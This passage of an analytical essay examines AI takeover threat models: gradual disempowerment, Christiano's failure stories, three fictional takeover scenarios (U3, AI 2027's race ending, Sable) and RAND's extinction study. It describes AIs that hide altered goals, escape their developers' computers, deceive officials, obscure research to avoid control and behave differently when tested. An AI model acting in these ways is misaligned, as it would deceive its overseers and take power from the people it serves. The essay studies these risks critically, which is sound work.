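If one of these applied, the number of AI copies would matter a great deal, because greater intelligence could not make up for having too few.

### Losing control without an attack

AI systems might not need to conspire if people put them in charge. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, gave a two-part account of how that could go wrong. He thought the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers was probably mistaken.

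The first part is about measurement. Trial and error works well when a goal is easy to measure over a short period. For example, a campaign can test which messages win a person's vote more easily than which ones help that person decide wisely. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching measurable goals, so those goals increasingly shape what happens. A police force that aims to cut complaints may at first do so by preventing crime, and later by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Investors may own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what the money achieves.

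For a time people notice such problems and correct the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI, which is also pursuing measurable goals. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because many of them really are getting richer.

The second part is closer to a conventional takeover. Training searches through a huge number of possible programs and keeps those that score well. A program that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because doing good work is an effective way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such programs. He expects them to be hard to remove, because rewarding systems that seem harmless also rewards systems that are good at seeming harmless.

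The danger comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might start a chain of failures. Or, without any visible disaster, military leaders might find that nobody carries out their orders. The first part of the story describes a passive loss of control, and the second ends in a takeover.

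Some readers took this to be a future without violence. Shulman complained that the wording misled them, because by then every effective army would consist of robots, and AI systems with the wrong goals would control or build them. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he expected people to lose before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than by losing such a war.

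He also said that the slow part might be short in calendar time, with perhaps about a year between things going wrong and robots taking over. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said the change would be hard to reverse because, once people have delegated the world's work to, say, 100 billion AI "employees", nearly everyone doing anything, loosely counting the AIs, would oppose taking the work back.

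### Handing over the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further and leave out the influence-seeking programs. They argue that steady progress in AI could permanently deprive people of influence without a plot or a sudden jump in ability. They start from the view that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without people.

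In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge will tend to lose to one that does not, and most of the money will no longer go to workers.

People could become richer while this happened. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that people controlled fell from all of it to a fifth, they would have twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. They think absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities, could plausibly end in extinction.

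States have depended on people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler cannot mistreat an army too badly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less, and they tend to be less answerable to citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and defended itself with automated forces might need its citizens even less.

Culture has depended on people surviving to pass it on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its human followers were gone.

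Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, using one institution to restrain another, often just moves the problem. For example, if the government taxes AI and gives everyone an income, people stop depending on employers and become completely dependent on a government that has less reason to listen to them.

There are some early signs of delegation to AI. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos and published in August 2026, one in five US workers said AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. The question was about tasks, so the result is only weak evidence that AI is gaining authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would be more informative, such as the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money AI spends without supervision.

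### Who would be left in charge

The main criticism is that somebody would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who would be people unless the law allowed AI to own things. Governments could also tax whatever AI earned. The likely result would be extreme inequality, with a few owners and officials holding nearly all the power. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* also thought power was more likely to end up with some humans, or with straightforwardly misaligned AI.

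Those last few people also seem unlikely to lose out. There might be a few dozen of them, running the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems were truthful, they would know what was coming, and they would be few enough to make a deal. The critique's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

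Kulveit replied that holding a title is different from having control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how it is spent. Shares and bank balances have value only while a state enforces the owner's rights. An AI that serves a government may also serve the institution at the expense of the person who nominally leads it.

Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II later lost the throne. This history supports Kulveit by showing that a title can outlast the power behind it. It also suggests that people who hold power notice when someone is taking it, and fight back.

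Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants, every AI could be aligned and people could still lose power through competition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues this in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, and treats this loss of power as the baseline outcome even if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. If "aligned" means that an AI gives people honest advice about their long-term interests, the loss is much harder to explain, because people could ask the AI how to stop it.

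According to the critique, the scenario is most distinctive when AI is moderately misaligned, bad enough to serve people poorly but not bad enough to seize power. The critique argues that this state probably would not last. Over several years, millions of AI systems could research the flaw, and they would either fix it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, in which case the danger is the familiar one of power-seeking AI. Shulman had raised a similar doubt about the first part of Christiano's story. The objection is strong if AI can do alignment research well and people use it for that. It is weaker if customers prefer AI that flatters them and companies find it profitable to supply it.

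In a sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is unlike most of history. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before such AI exists.

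Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's point makes a smooth loss of human control less likely, but it doesn't show that the future is safe. A backlash might lead to effective limits on AI, or to a conflict in which each side automates its forces more quickly.

### Why this route needs no new technology

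The gradual scenarios require no discovery outside AI. In them, people buy software, replace staff, automate offices or armies, and change the law to accommodate these changes. AI would have to become better or cheaper than people at most kinds of work, and automating manual jobs would require suitable robots, which do not yet exist. Companies are already trying to sell both AI and robots for these purposes.

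People also give the AI what Karnofsky's attackers would have to obtain for themselves. An AI that already runs the data centres does not need a secret base, and one that already operates an army does not need to defeat it. Hostile systems would not have to find one another, because competition between companies and countries would lead to the same result without a plan. Proving that molecular nanotechnology is impossible would therefore barely change the likelihood of this route.

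A takeover by ordinary means would involve replacing workers and rewriting laws, which normally takes years, and people could refuse to go on at each stage. Early steps are also the easiest to undo, since a company that dismisses its accountants this year can hire them back next year. Kulveit and colleagues expect reversal to become harder before automation is complete, because people stop training for work they think AI will soon do. After a generation or so, there might be no accountants to hire.

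## Three detailed takeover stories and the technology they use

Three stories from 2025 describe what could happen between a company training a dangerous AI and people losing control of the world, and two of them include dates. Arguments about intelligence or numbers leave out most of these events. With the stories, readers can check, stage by stage, which tools the takeover depends on in each one.

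### The stories in outline

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), Joshua Clymer imagines a company whose AI, U3, runs most of the firm's experiments by the end of 2025. Training has worn away U3's original good intentions, and U3 hides the change. In March 2026 it gains control of its developer's computers. Copies spread to other countries, earn money and buy chips. Within months U3 starts a war between the United States and China, then releases a plague, and by January 2027 only 3% of people are alive. Human recruits help U3 rebuild industry until 2031, when robots outnumber human workers and U3 no longer needs people. It could then kill the survivors, but a trace of its early morality remains, so it keeps them in comfortable glass domes.

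*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a slower story with two endings. They split in October 2027, when a committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The AI designs a more capable successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals, and in 2028 it directs a military build-up and a fast-growing economy of robots and factories. In 2029 it joins forces with its Chinese counterpart under a peace agreement that people welcome. The combined AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones kill the rest.

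Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ends up with goals that its developer never intended. It escapes to computers outside the developer's control, acquires money and recruits people. A plague then strikes, and the survivors turn to AI for treatments and to robots for the work that the dead and the sick used to do, so people build much of the industry Sable needs. Sable puts off making itself far more intelligent until it knows how to do that without changing its goals. Once it is far more intelligent, it develops molecular machines and remakes the planet, and nobody survives.

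### Where each stage falls on the scale

The table sorts the stages by the most speculative tool each one uses, leaving aside how capable the AI is.

| Story | Stage | Main tools | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| U3 | Taking over its developer's computers | Hacking | In use today |
| U3 | Spreading to other countries | Espionage, hacking | In use today |
| U3 | Earning money and buying chips | Online work, trading, fraud | In use today |
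| U3 | Recruiting people | Pay, persuasion, threats | In use today |
| U3 | Starting a war | Deception, existing weapons | In use today |
| U3 | Releasing a plague | Mirror life | Dependent on new science |
| U3 | Defeating the remaining armies | Malware, drones, armed robots | Extension of today's engineering |
| U3 | Rebuilding industry | Human labour, later robots | Extension of today's engineering |
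| Race ending | Building a loyal successor | A reliable way to set an AI's goals | Dependent on new science |
| Race ending | Gaining the trust of officials | Advice, office politics, lobbying | In use today |
| Race ending | Building up weapons | New drones, missiles and interceptors | Extension of today's engineering |
| Race ending | Building a robot economy | Factories, general-purpose robots | Extension of today's engineering |
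| Race ending | Joining with the Chinese AI | A shared successor that both AIs can verify | Dependent on new science |
| Race ending | Killing everyone | Newly designed germs, drones | Dependent on new science |
| Race ending | Expanding into space | Industry on other planets, brain scanning | Dependent on new science |
| Sable | Gaining computers | Hacking, renting | In use today |
| Sable | Acquiring money | Trade, theft | In use today |
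| Sable | Recruiting people | Pay, persuasion | In use today |
| Sable | Releasing a plague | A newly designed germ | Dependent on new science |
| Sable | Rebuilding industry | General-purpose robots | Extension of today's engineering |
| Sable | Increasing its own intelligence | A reliable way to set an AI's goals | Dependent on new science |
| Sable | Remaking the planet | Molecular machines | Dependent on new science |

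Some of these placements are debatable. Researchers already alter viruses, so someone could call the newly designed germs an extension of today's engineering. But the germs in these stories have combinations of properties that no known germ has, and nobody has shown that such combinations are possible.

Nine of the 22 stages use only tools that people already have, and eight depend on new science. If a scenario is as speculative as its most speculative step, none of the three stories counts as a takeover by ordinary means. The stories differ a good deal, though, in how much of each would remain without the new science.

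### The plague in a near-term story

Clymer's story looks the most ordinary. It starts in February 2025 with an AI product much like those then on sale, and seven of its eight stages need no new science. The exception is the plague, which U3 makes from mirror life, and most of the later events depend on it. U3 had hoped the war would become nuclear, but it damages both countries without destroying either. Governments surrender and recruits come to U3's bases because people are dying and U3 has the cure. If mirror life is impossible, or takes ten years to develop, the story as written stops with two damaged but functioning countries and a hostile AI hidden in their computers.

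Clymer mentions that in 2024 researchers thought mirror life was at least a decade away. In Clymer's story, U3 develops it in about four months. By then U3 is working at around a thousand times the speed of human experts. That speed-up alone would shorten ten years to less than four days, but Clymer does not assume that the research takes only thinking. Experiments that last for days are U3's biggest bottleneck, so the research goes only about thirty times faster.

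Even thirty times faster is a strong assumption. U3 reaches that speed by replacing many experiments with simulations, the step that titotal, the physicist who investigated Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, considers least believable. U3 also has to make two other molecular-scale inventions before it can make mirror life. The story has no self-copying diamond machines, but it depends on a similar laboratory breakthrough, made in secret within months, that produces something able to copy itself and spread around the world.

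In Clymer's story, U3's hacking and money don't amount to a takeover. U3 decides that it needs a weapon of mass destruction because people still have far more control over the physical world than it does. This conflicts with Clymer's statement that humanity has "already lost" once U3 controls its developer's data centres and has a hidden supply of chips.

### Waiting instead of inventing

Rival AI systems are becoming more numerous and more capable, so U3 can't wait for generals to put it in charge of armies or for companies to hand over the economy. It chooses a faster and more violent route. The AI in *AI 2027* can wait because its only serious rival is a Chinese AI, and the two reach an agreement.

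In the race ending, people lose control before the AI uses robots or a plague against them. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. At that point the AI has no robot army and has released no germ, but it has become the best adviser that politicians and officials have ever had, and it tilts its advice in its own favour. An open coup would still be risky because people could probably switch it off, so it spends the next two and a half years letting them build its robots and weapons before it releases the plague.

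The race ending is therefore closer to Christiano's and Kulveit's accounts of people handing over power than to Clymer's war. Removing the designed germs from the story would remove the extinction but leave most of the takeover. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has objected that defences against the attack would also have improved by then.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also avoid assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. They aren't sure it could, and they say the plot would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That makes the story more believable in one way, but it also makes the plot depend more on human mistakes. Leaders have to ignore the warnings of their own safety staff, refuse a Chinese offer of a pause treaty that most of the American public supports, and then take people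 out of military decisions.

One scientific advance does come before the loss of control, though it is easy to miss because it is software. In AI 2027, the AI that survives the committee's vote has the same problem as its makers, because it wants to build something more intelligent than itself that shares its goals. The people in the story can't do this, but the AI can, with 300,000 copies working at about sixty times human speed. Sable has to solve the same problem before it becomes a superintelligence. Later in the race ending, the two countries' AIs design a joint successor that will keep to their bargain, using a technique that AI 2027 describes as impossible today.

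Such a technique would be at least as valuable to people as to a hostile AI. If people obtained it first, they could give the next system the goals they wanted. In the race ending, the AI makes its research reports needlessly confusing so that nobody can use its discoveries to control it. The plot depends on whether researchers could learn the technique from weaker or more honest AI systems, and information about germs or robots would not settle that.

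### What the authors claim for their stories

Clymer calls the story a "worst nightmare" and says it is not a prediction, since he does not expect progress to be so fast or AI so hard to tame. Halfway through, he interrupts the story to complain about how hard it is to write. He was a 22-year-old programmer who had not studied biology seriously since high school, and he was trying to invent plans for a godlike superintelligence. He was tempted to stop there and let readers assume that U3 would win somehow. He rejects this as a "superintelligence of the gaps", a play on "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained.

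Clymer continues the story, wanting to see an ending before believing in one, but warns that the guesses are "probably wildly off". Clymer asks readers who object that the experiments would take too long, or that governments would respond differently, to remember how much more capable an AI of that power would be than a blogger writing on a Sunday afternoon. That is a fair point about particular moves. But if readers have to excuse the unconvincing steps for this reason, they can't treat the convincing ones as evidence for the story. The argument then rests again on the general claim that a superintelligence would find a way, even though the story was meant to show how it could.

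*AI 2027* is more ambitious because it aims for predictive accuracy. It presents its story as a best guess, though it also calls the task impossible and compares it to forecasting a third world war. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. It describes the story as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, when AI begins to speed up its own development. It says the improvement in AI it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

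They make the same chess comparison as MIRI for the later events, but they describe specific moves because stopping at the abstract claim that the AI would win would have lost much of the project's value. They say they are "not particularly attached" to this scenario and explored many other branches while writing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares are the least committed to the details of their story. They present Sable's path as one of many possible paths, so refuting every stage of it would not refute their argument.

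### How the authors of *AI 2027* have revised their dates

The authors' modal year, the single most likely one, was 2027, though the title led many people to think they were confident about it. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%, were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, corrects several newspapers that had compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated the delay.

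The table gives median dates for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The dates moved later for nine months and then started to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the reversal to faster progress in programming. Both forecasters brought this milestone forward by about a year and a half, which gives the approximate dates in the last row. They also brought forward full automation of coding, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August 2026 they moved their forecasts slightly earlier again and clarified that from then on the dates assumed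 development would go as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Some of the earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so the dates in the series are not exactly comparable.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. On this measure, the world was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters all now thought that an AI better than people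 at AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

Some people accept METR's findings but not that conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the findings are about how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often agree that AI research will soon be automated. They doubt that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, because an AI that excels at AI research may still lack the data it needs to become an expert in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on whether it would.

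The remaining disagreement is smaller than the argument over 2027 might suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that a rapid burst of AI-driven research would produce AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the two estimates were not hugely different and that either would justify serious preparation.

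All of these dates are for AI capabilities, not for a takeover. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the killing starts two and a half years later, after the AI has built its robot economy. The revisions change when that period starts but not how long it lasts, which depends more on factories, mines and power stations than on software.

### What a detailed story can show

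A good story can answer the complaint that nobody can say how a takeover would happen, because it lays out stages that each make the next possible. Readers can also find where the stages don't fit together, which is hard to do with a claim that a superior mind would think of something.

Some of the misfits are trivial. In Clymer's story the war begins in July 2026, and the plague, which comes two weeks later, is dated June. The robots in *AI 2027* are a more interesting case. At the end of 2028, factories are making a million a month. The authors say that an independent robot economy would double in about a year, and that trade with people makes the doubling time shorter. If robot production grows at the same rate as the economy, the total number built by a given date is

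robots built so far = robots built per year at that date × doubling time in years ÷ 0.69

With a doubling time of one year, production reaches about 34 million robots a year by mid-2030, and the total is about 50 million. With a doubling time of six months, the total is about 70 million. Even the larger total is less than one robot for every hundred people then alive, yet the robots are supposed to take over all of industry when everyone dies. The story may assume a still shorter doubling time or much more capable robots. Either way, the calculation reveals an assumption that a vaguer story would have hidden. A reader of Clymer's story raised a similar doubt, objecting that the surviving 3% of humanity, roughly 250 million people, could not keep the necessary industries going.

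A story can be coherent without being probable, however. *AI 2027* has a second ending, written after the race ending and meant to be as plausible as possible, in which the committee slows down and people stay in control. Both endings start from the same meeting, where two changed votes would have reversed the decision. Neither ending shows how often a real committee would vote to slow down. Extra detail also tends to make a story feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

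The three stories don't count as three separate findings, because their writers are connected. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story, and Larsen used to do research at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The plague in all three stories could mean that careful people keep arriving at the same answer, or that they talk to one another.

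A dated story has one advantage over an argument, because events can contradict it. Nearly all the dates in Clymer's story have passed, and no war or plague of the kind he described has occurred, but he never claimed that either would. *AI 2027* was meant to be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the story, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the story had predicted would happen by the middle of the year.

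This is a respectable record for a forecast of AI development and a reason to take the authors' views on that subject seriously. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because the graded predictions concern things like computing power, research speed, revenue and test scores. The race ending also requires an AI that hides its goals, leaders who keep trusting it after a warning, and germs that do what no germ has done. In the story, the leaders first face a real test in October 2027, when the committee votes.

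## The view that without new technology a takeover would be hard, slow and visible

In all three stories a plague causes most of the deaths, and in two of them nobody survives. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubted that killing everyone would be so easy. RAND is an American research institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer worked with Lathrop and Moon, an engineer and a mathematician, to try to work out in detail how AI could cause human extinction. They published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

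The team knew that some people expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but studied three dangers that people already worry about: nuclear war, disease and climate change. The study is therefore a fairly direct test of what an AI could do to humanity without nanotechnology.

### Looking for a counterexample

Vermeer explained the reasoning in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all. One convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis, so the team looked for one.

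The team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and ignored scenarios in which civilisation collapsed but some people survived. It also asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether one would try. This avoids the long dispute about what goals AI systems will have, and makes the findings equally relevant to a person who uses AI as a weapon. But it also means that the study can't provide a probability of extinction, which depends on the chance of an attempt as well as the chance of success. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but Vermeer and his colleagues doubted that such figures help policymakers and didn't want to provide one.

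The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend. If the team couldn't show whether a scenario would work, the hypothesis would still stand, but a worried reader would have learned little. Three cases also can't establish a claim about every possible scenario. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on such dangers, complained that the team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three.

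### Nuclear war

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would most likely survive. Humanity is too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

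The comparison with the meteor is weaker than it sounds, because it shows that a nuclear winter would be milder than a disaster that killed most large animals, but not how mild it must be for people to survive. Other researchers are less confident that people would survive. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that names both nuclear war and malicious use of AI, among 17 global threats to health, as possible causes of extinction this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that the study rates both as unlikely. This rating is compatible with RAND's "most likely", though the emphasis is very different.

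According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the RAND report concluded that an AI could not at present start a nuclear war, because the systems that control the weapons have strict safeguards. This could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions, or if an AI gained unauthorised access. RAND's finding about survival assumes that these safeguards have already failed, so it doesn't depend on them. The safeguards matter much more for a takeover, because a government may give up a great deal to avoid a nuclear attack, even one that would leave most of humanity alive.

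### Disease

Past plagues killed huge numbers of people without ending the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. If 4,000 survivors would be enough, an attacker who wanted extinction would have to kill all but about one person in two million.

The survivors would be scattered, however. In a city of a million people, a disease that deadly would leave about a hundred, who would have to find one another and feed themselves. RAND accepts in its report that a much smaller humanity would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). So the number of survivors just after an attack isn't enough to show whether the species would last.

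Vermeer's team judged that someone could probably design pathogens that would kill nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be people who were never infected. Some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, and could not rule it out.

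These pathogens depend on new science, like the newly designed germs in the stories, so "probably" is the team's judgement about the future. AI also plays a smaller part in this scenario than in the three stories. According to ABC News, people oversee and carry out the attack in the report's scenario, and AI helps design the pathogen.

### A hotter planet

Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team expected people to survive ordinary climate change, even if AI accelerated it, because they could move to places that remained habitable, at the poles if necessary.

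The report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team kept its hypothesis only because it found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing the scenario. A company or government could in principle order the same production without AI.

The case that came closest to disproving the hypothesis depends the least on new science. But it would need an enormous amount of industrial work, which would be hard to hide.

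### Four things an AI would need

The team drew a list of capabilities from the three cases and concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail in an attempt to cause human extinction. The table's middle column gives the team's reasons. The last column compares extinction with a takeover, which the team did not study.

| Capability | Why extinction would require it | Whether a takeover would |
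|---|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | None of the scenarios could happen by accident | No, since wanting power would be enough |
| Control of key physical systems | Something has to operate the weapons or the factories | Yes, though people could operate them for the AI |
| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | It would need human help, and people who discovered the plan would stop it | Persuasion probably, but secrecy only if people would object |
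| The ability to keep running without people | Society would collapse before the last survivors were dead | No, as long as people stay alive and keep working |

The first and last requirements are the most demanding, and a takeover needs neither.

Vermeer's answer to whether AI will one day kill everyone is that "it is not absurd to say it could". He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, since companies are already trying to make AI more autonomous and researchers have seen models scheme and deceive. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an advisory council at OpenAI, is more sceptical. He told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water".

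### Why the team expected time to respond

The list also explains why RAND expected an extinction threat to develop slowly. An AI would first have to gain control of physical systems, either by waiting for people to connect them to AI or by infiltrating them. It would then need to get factories or laboratories to do a great deal of work while hiding the purpose. After the first attack, it would have to find the survivors while the power grid and data centres were losing their staff. People could interrupt the plan at any of these stages.

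A nuclear war could be over in hours, and the team itself imagined a disease that would spread quickly around the world. The slow steps would be the preparation and the search for survivors. By the time of the search, most people who might have organised a defence would be dead, so any useful warning would have to come during the preparation.

Whether people would notice a takeover attempt in time depends on what they are monitoring. They monitor the atmosphere closely. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of an ozone-destroying gas that almost every country had agreed to stop making, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. Releasing 300 million tonnes of a gas over twenty years would mean yearly emissions more than a thousand times as large. But the illegal emissions had begun around 2012, about six years before anyone reported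 them. A six-year delay would be short enough to catch a slow poisoning of the air, but far too long to catch an epidemic.

People are much worse at monitoring AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND publication, finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Developers do most of the testing themselves, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. People might therefore notice preparations that involve chemical plants but miss those inside a data centre.

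Noticing the danger would also help little if nobody could do anything about it. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe RAND exercises that rehearsed such a crisis. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer considered drastic technical measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice against a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. He concluded that the existing tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective, so preventing the situation was most important.

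That paper came out six months after the extinction study, and it makes the expected delay less reassuring. It covers only the worst case and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which could work well against an AI that was still in one place. Together, Vermeer's two studies suggest that people would probably have time, but that they would need to use most of it before the AI spread, which would require someone to recognise the threat while it still looked like a fault in one company's software.

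### Conquerors rarely kill everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory objected mainly that RAND had used the wrong threshold. People who seize power usually do it by showing enough strength that others stop resisting, and seldom by killing everybody in the territory they want.

The organisation's example comes from its own country. On 14 May 1940, German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless. The share of the population that died was

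1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

The same share of today's world population would be about a million people, while RAND's standard for extinction requires more than eight billion deaths. If taking control really involves so few deaths, an AI could take over without coming close to causing extinction.

But the Dutch didn't surrender only because of the bombing. Germany had invaded four days earlier, its troops had already reached Rotterdam, and its commanders threatened to bomb Utrecht next. About 2,300 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting. Counting them brings the share to about 0.04%, which is still tiny, but the first figure also leaves out that the Dutch faced an invading army that could occupy the rest of their country.

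Britain's experience over the following year is a better comparison for an AI without an army. German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians, or 0.09% of the population, which is seven times the share of the Dutch population that died in Rotterdam, but Britain did not surrender. The German army was across the Channel, and bombers could not arrest ministers or run the railways. Japan surrendered in 1945 after two atomic bombs, before any invasion of its main islands. By then it had lost most of its navy, the Soviet Union had just attacked it, and an American invasion force was preparing to land.

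None of these countries faced an AI. An AI that could damage a country but not occupy it would be in roughly the same position as the German air force in 1940, unless people were willing to enforce its orders. The Observatory thinks an AI might recruit such people by shaping what they believe or by hiring them with stolen money. That may be right, but the argument then depends on whether an AI could recruit enough helpers, and the bombing of Rotterdam doesn't provide evidence about that.

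Another difference is that the Dutch surrender lasted only five years, until Allied armies that had never surrendered drove the Germans out. An AI that frightened one country into obedience would still face the others. To make its takeover last, it would need either many surrenders at about the same time or enough strength to hold its gains against the remaining countries.

The analogy fits much better once people have given an AI an army, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. A small demonstration of force might then be enough, as it was in 1940, but people would already have given up most of their power to resist.

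### Extinction after a takeover

One reader objected that the Observatory was moving the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately chosen to study extinction. The objection is fair on the subject of takeover. But the Observatory was also making a point about extinction, since an AI that had already gained control could kill everyone later, by any method and over any length of time.

This is a serious gap in the study. Most of the obstacles that RAND found depend on people being free to monitor the air, guard weapons, isolate themselves from disease and investigate suspicious orders for chemicals. An AI that governed them could forbid much of this. Extinction wouldn't follow automatically, because the AI would still need a reason to want everyone dead and some way to manage without them. But even if a direct attack would probably fail, people might not be safe under an AI's rule.

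RAND therefore answered a narrower question than the one in its title. It found that an AI using roughly the means people have now would have great difficulty killing everyone in a direct attack, with real uncertainty about disease and greenhouse gases. It did not study how hard it would be for an AI to take power and keep it.

This affects the advice that Vermeer draws from the study. He opposes stopping AI development as a precaution, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends measures that would help whether or not AI is dangerous, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. His argument against stopping is less secure than his case for these measures, because it weighs the benefits of AI against extinction alone. A takeover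 that left everyone alive would also be a very great harm, and the study does not estimate how likely that is.

### A takeover that nobody sees

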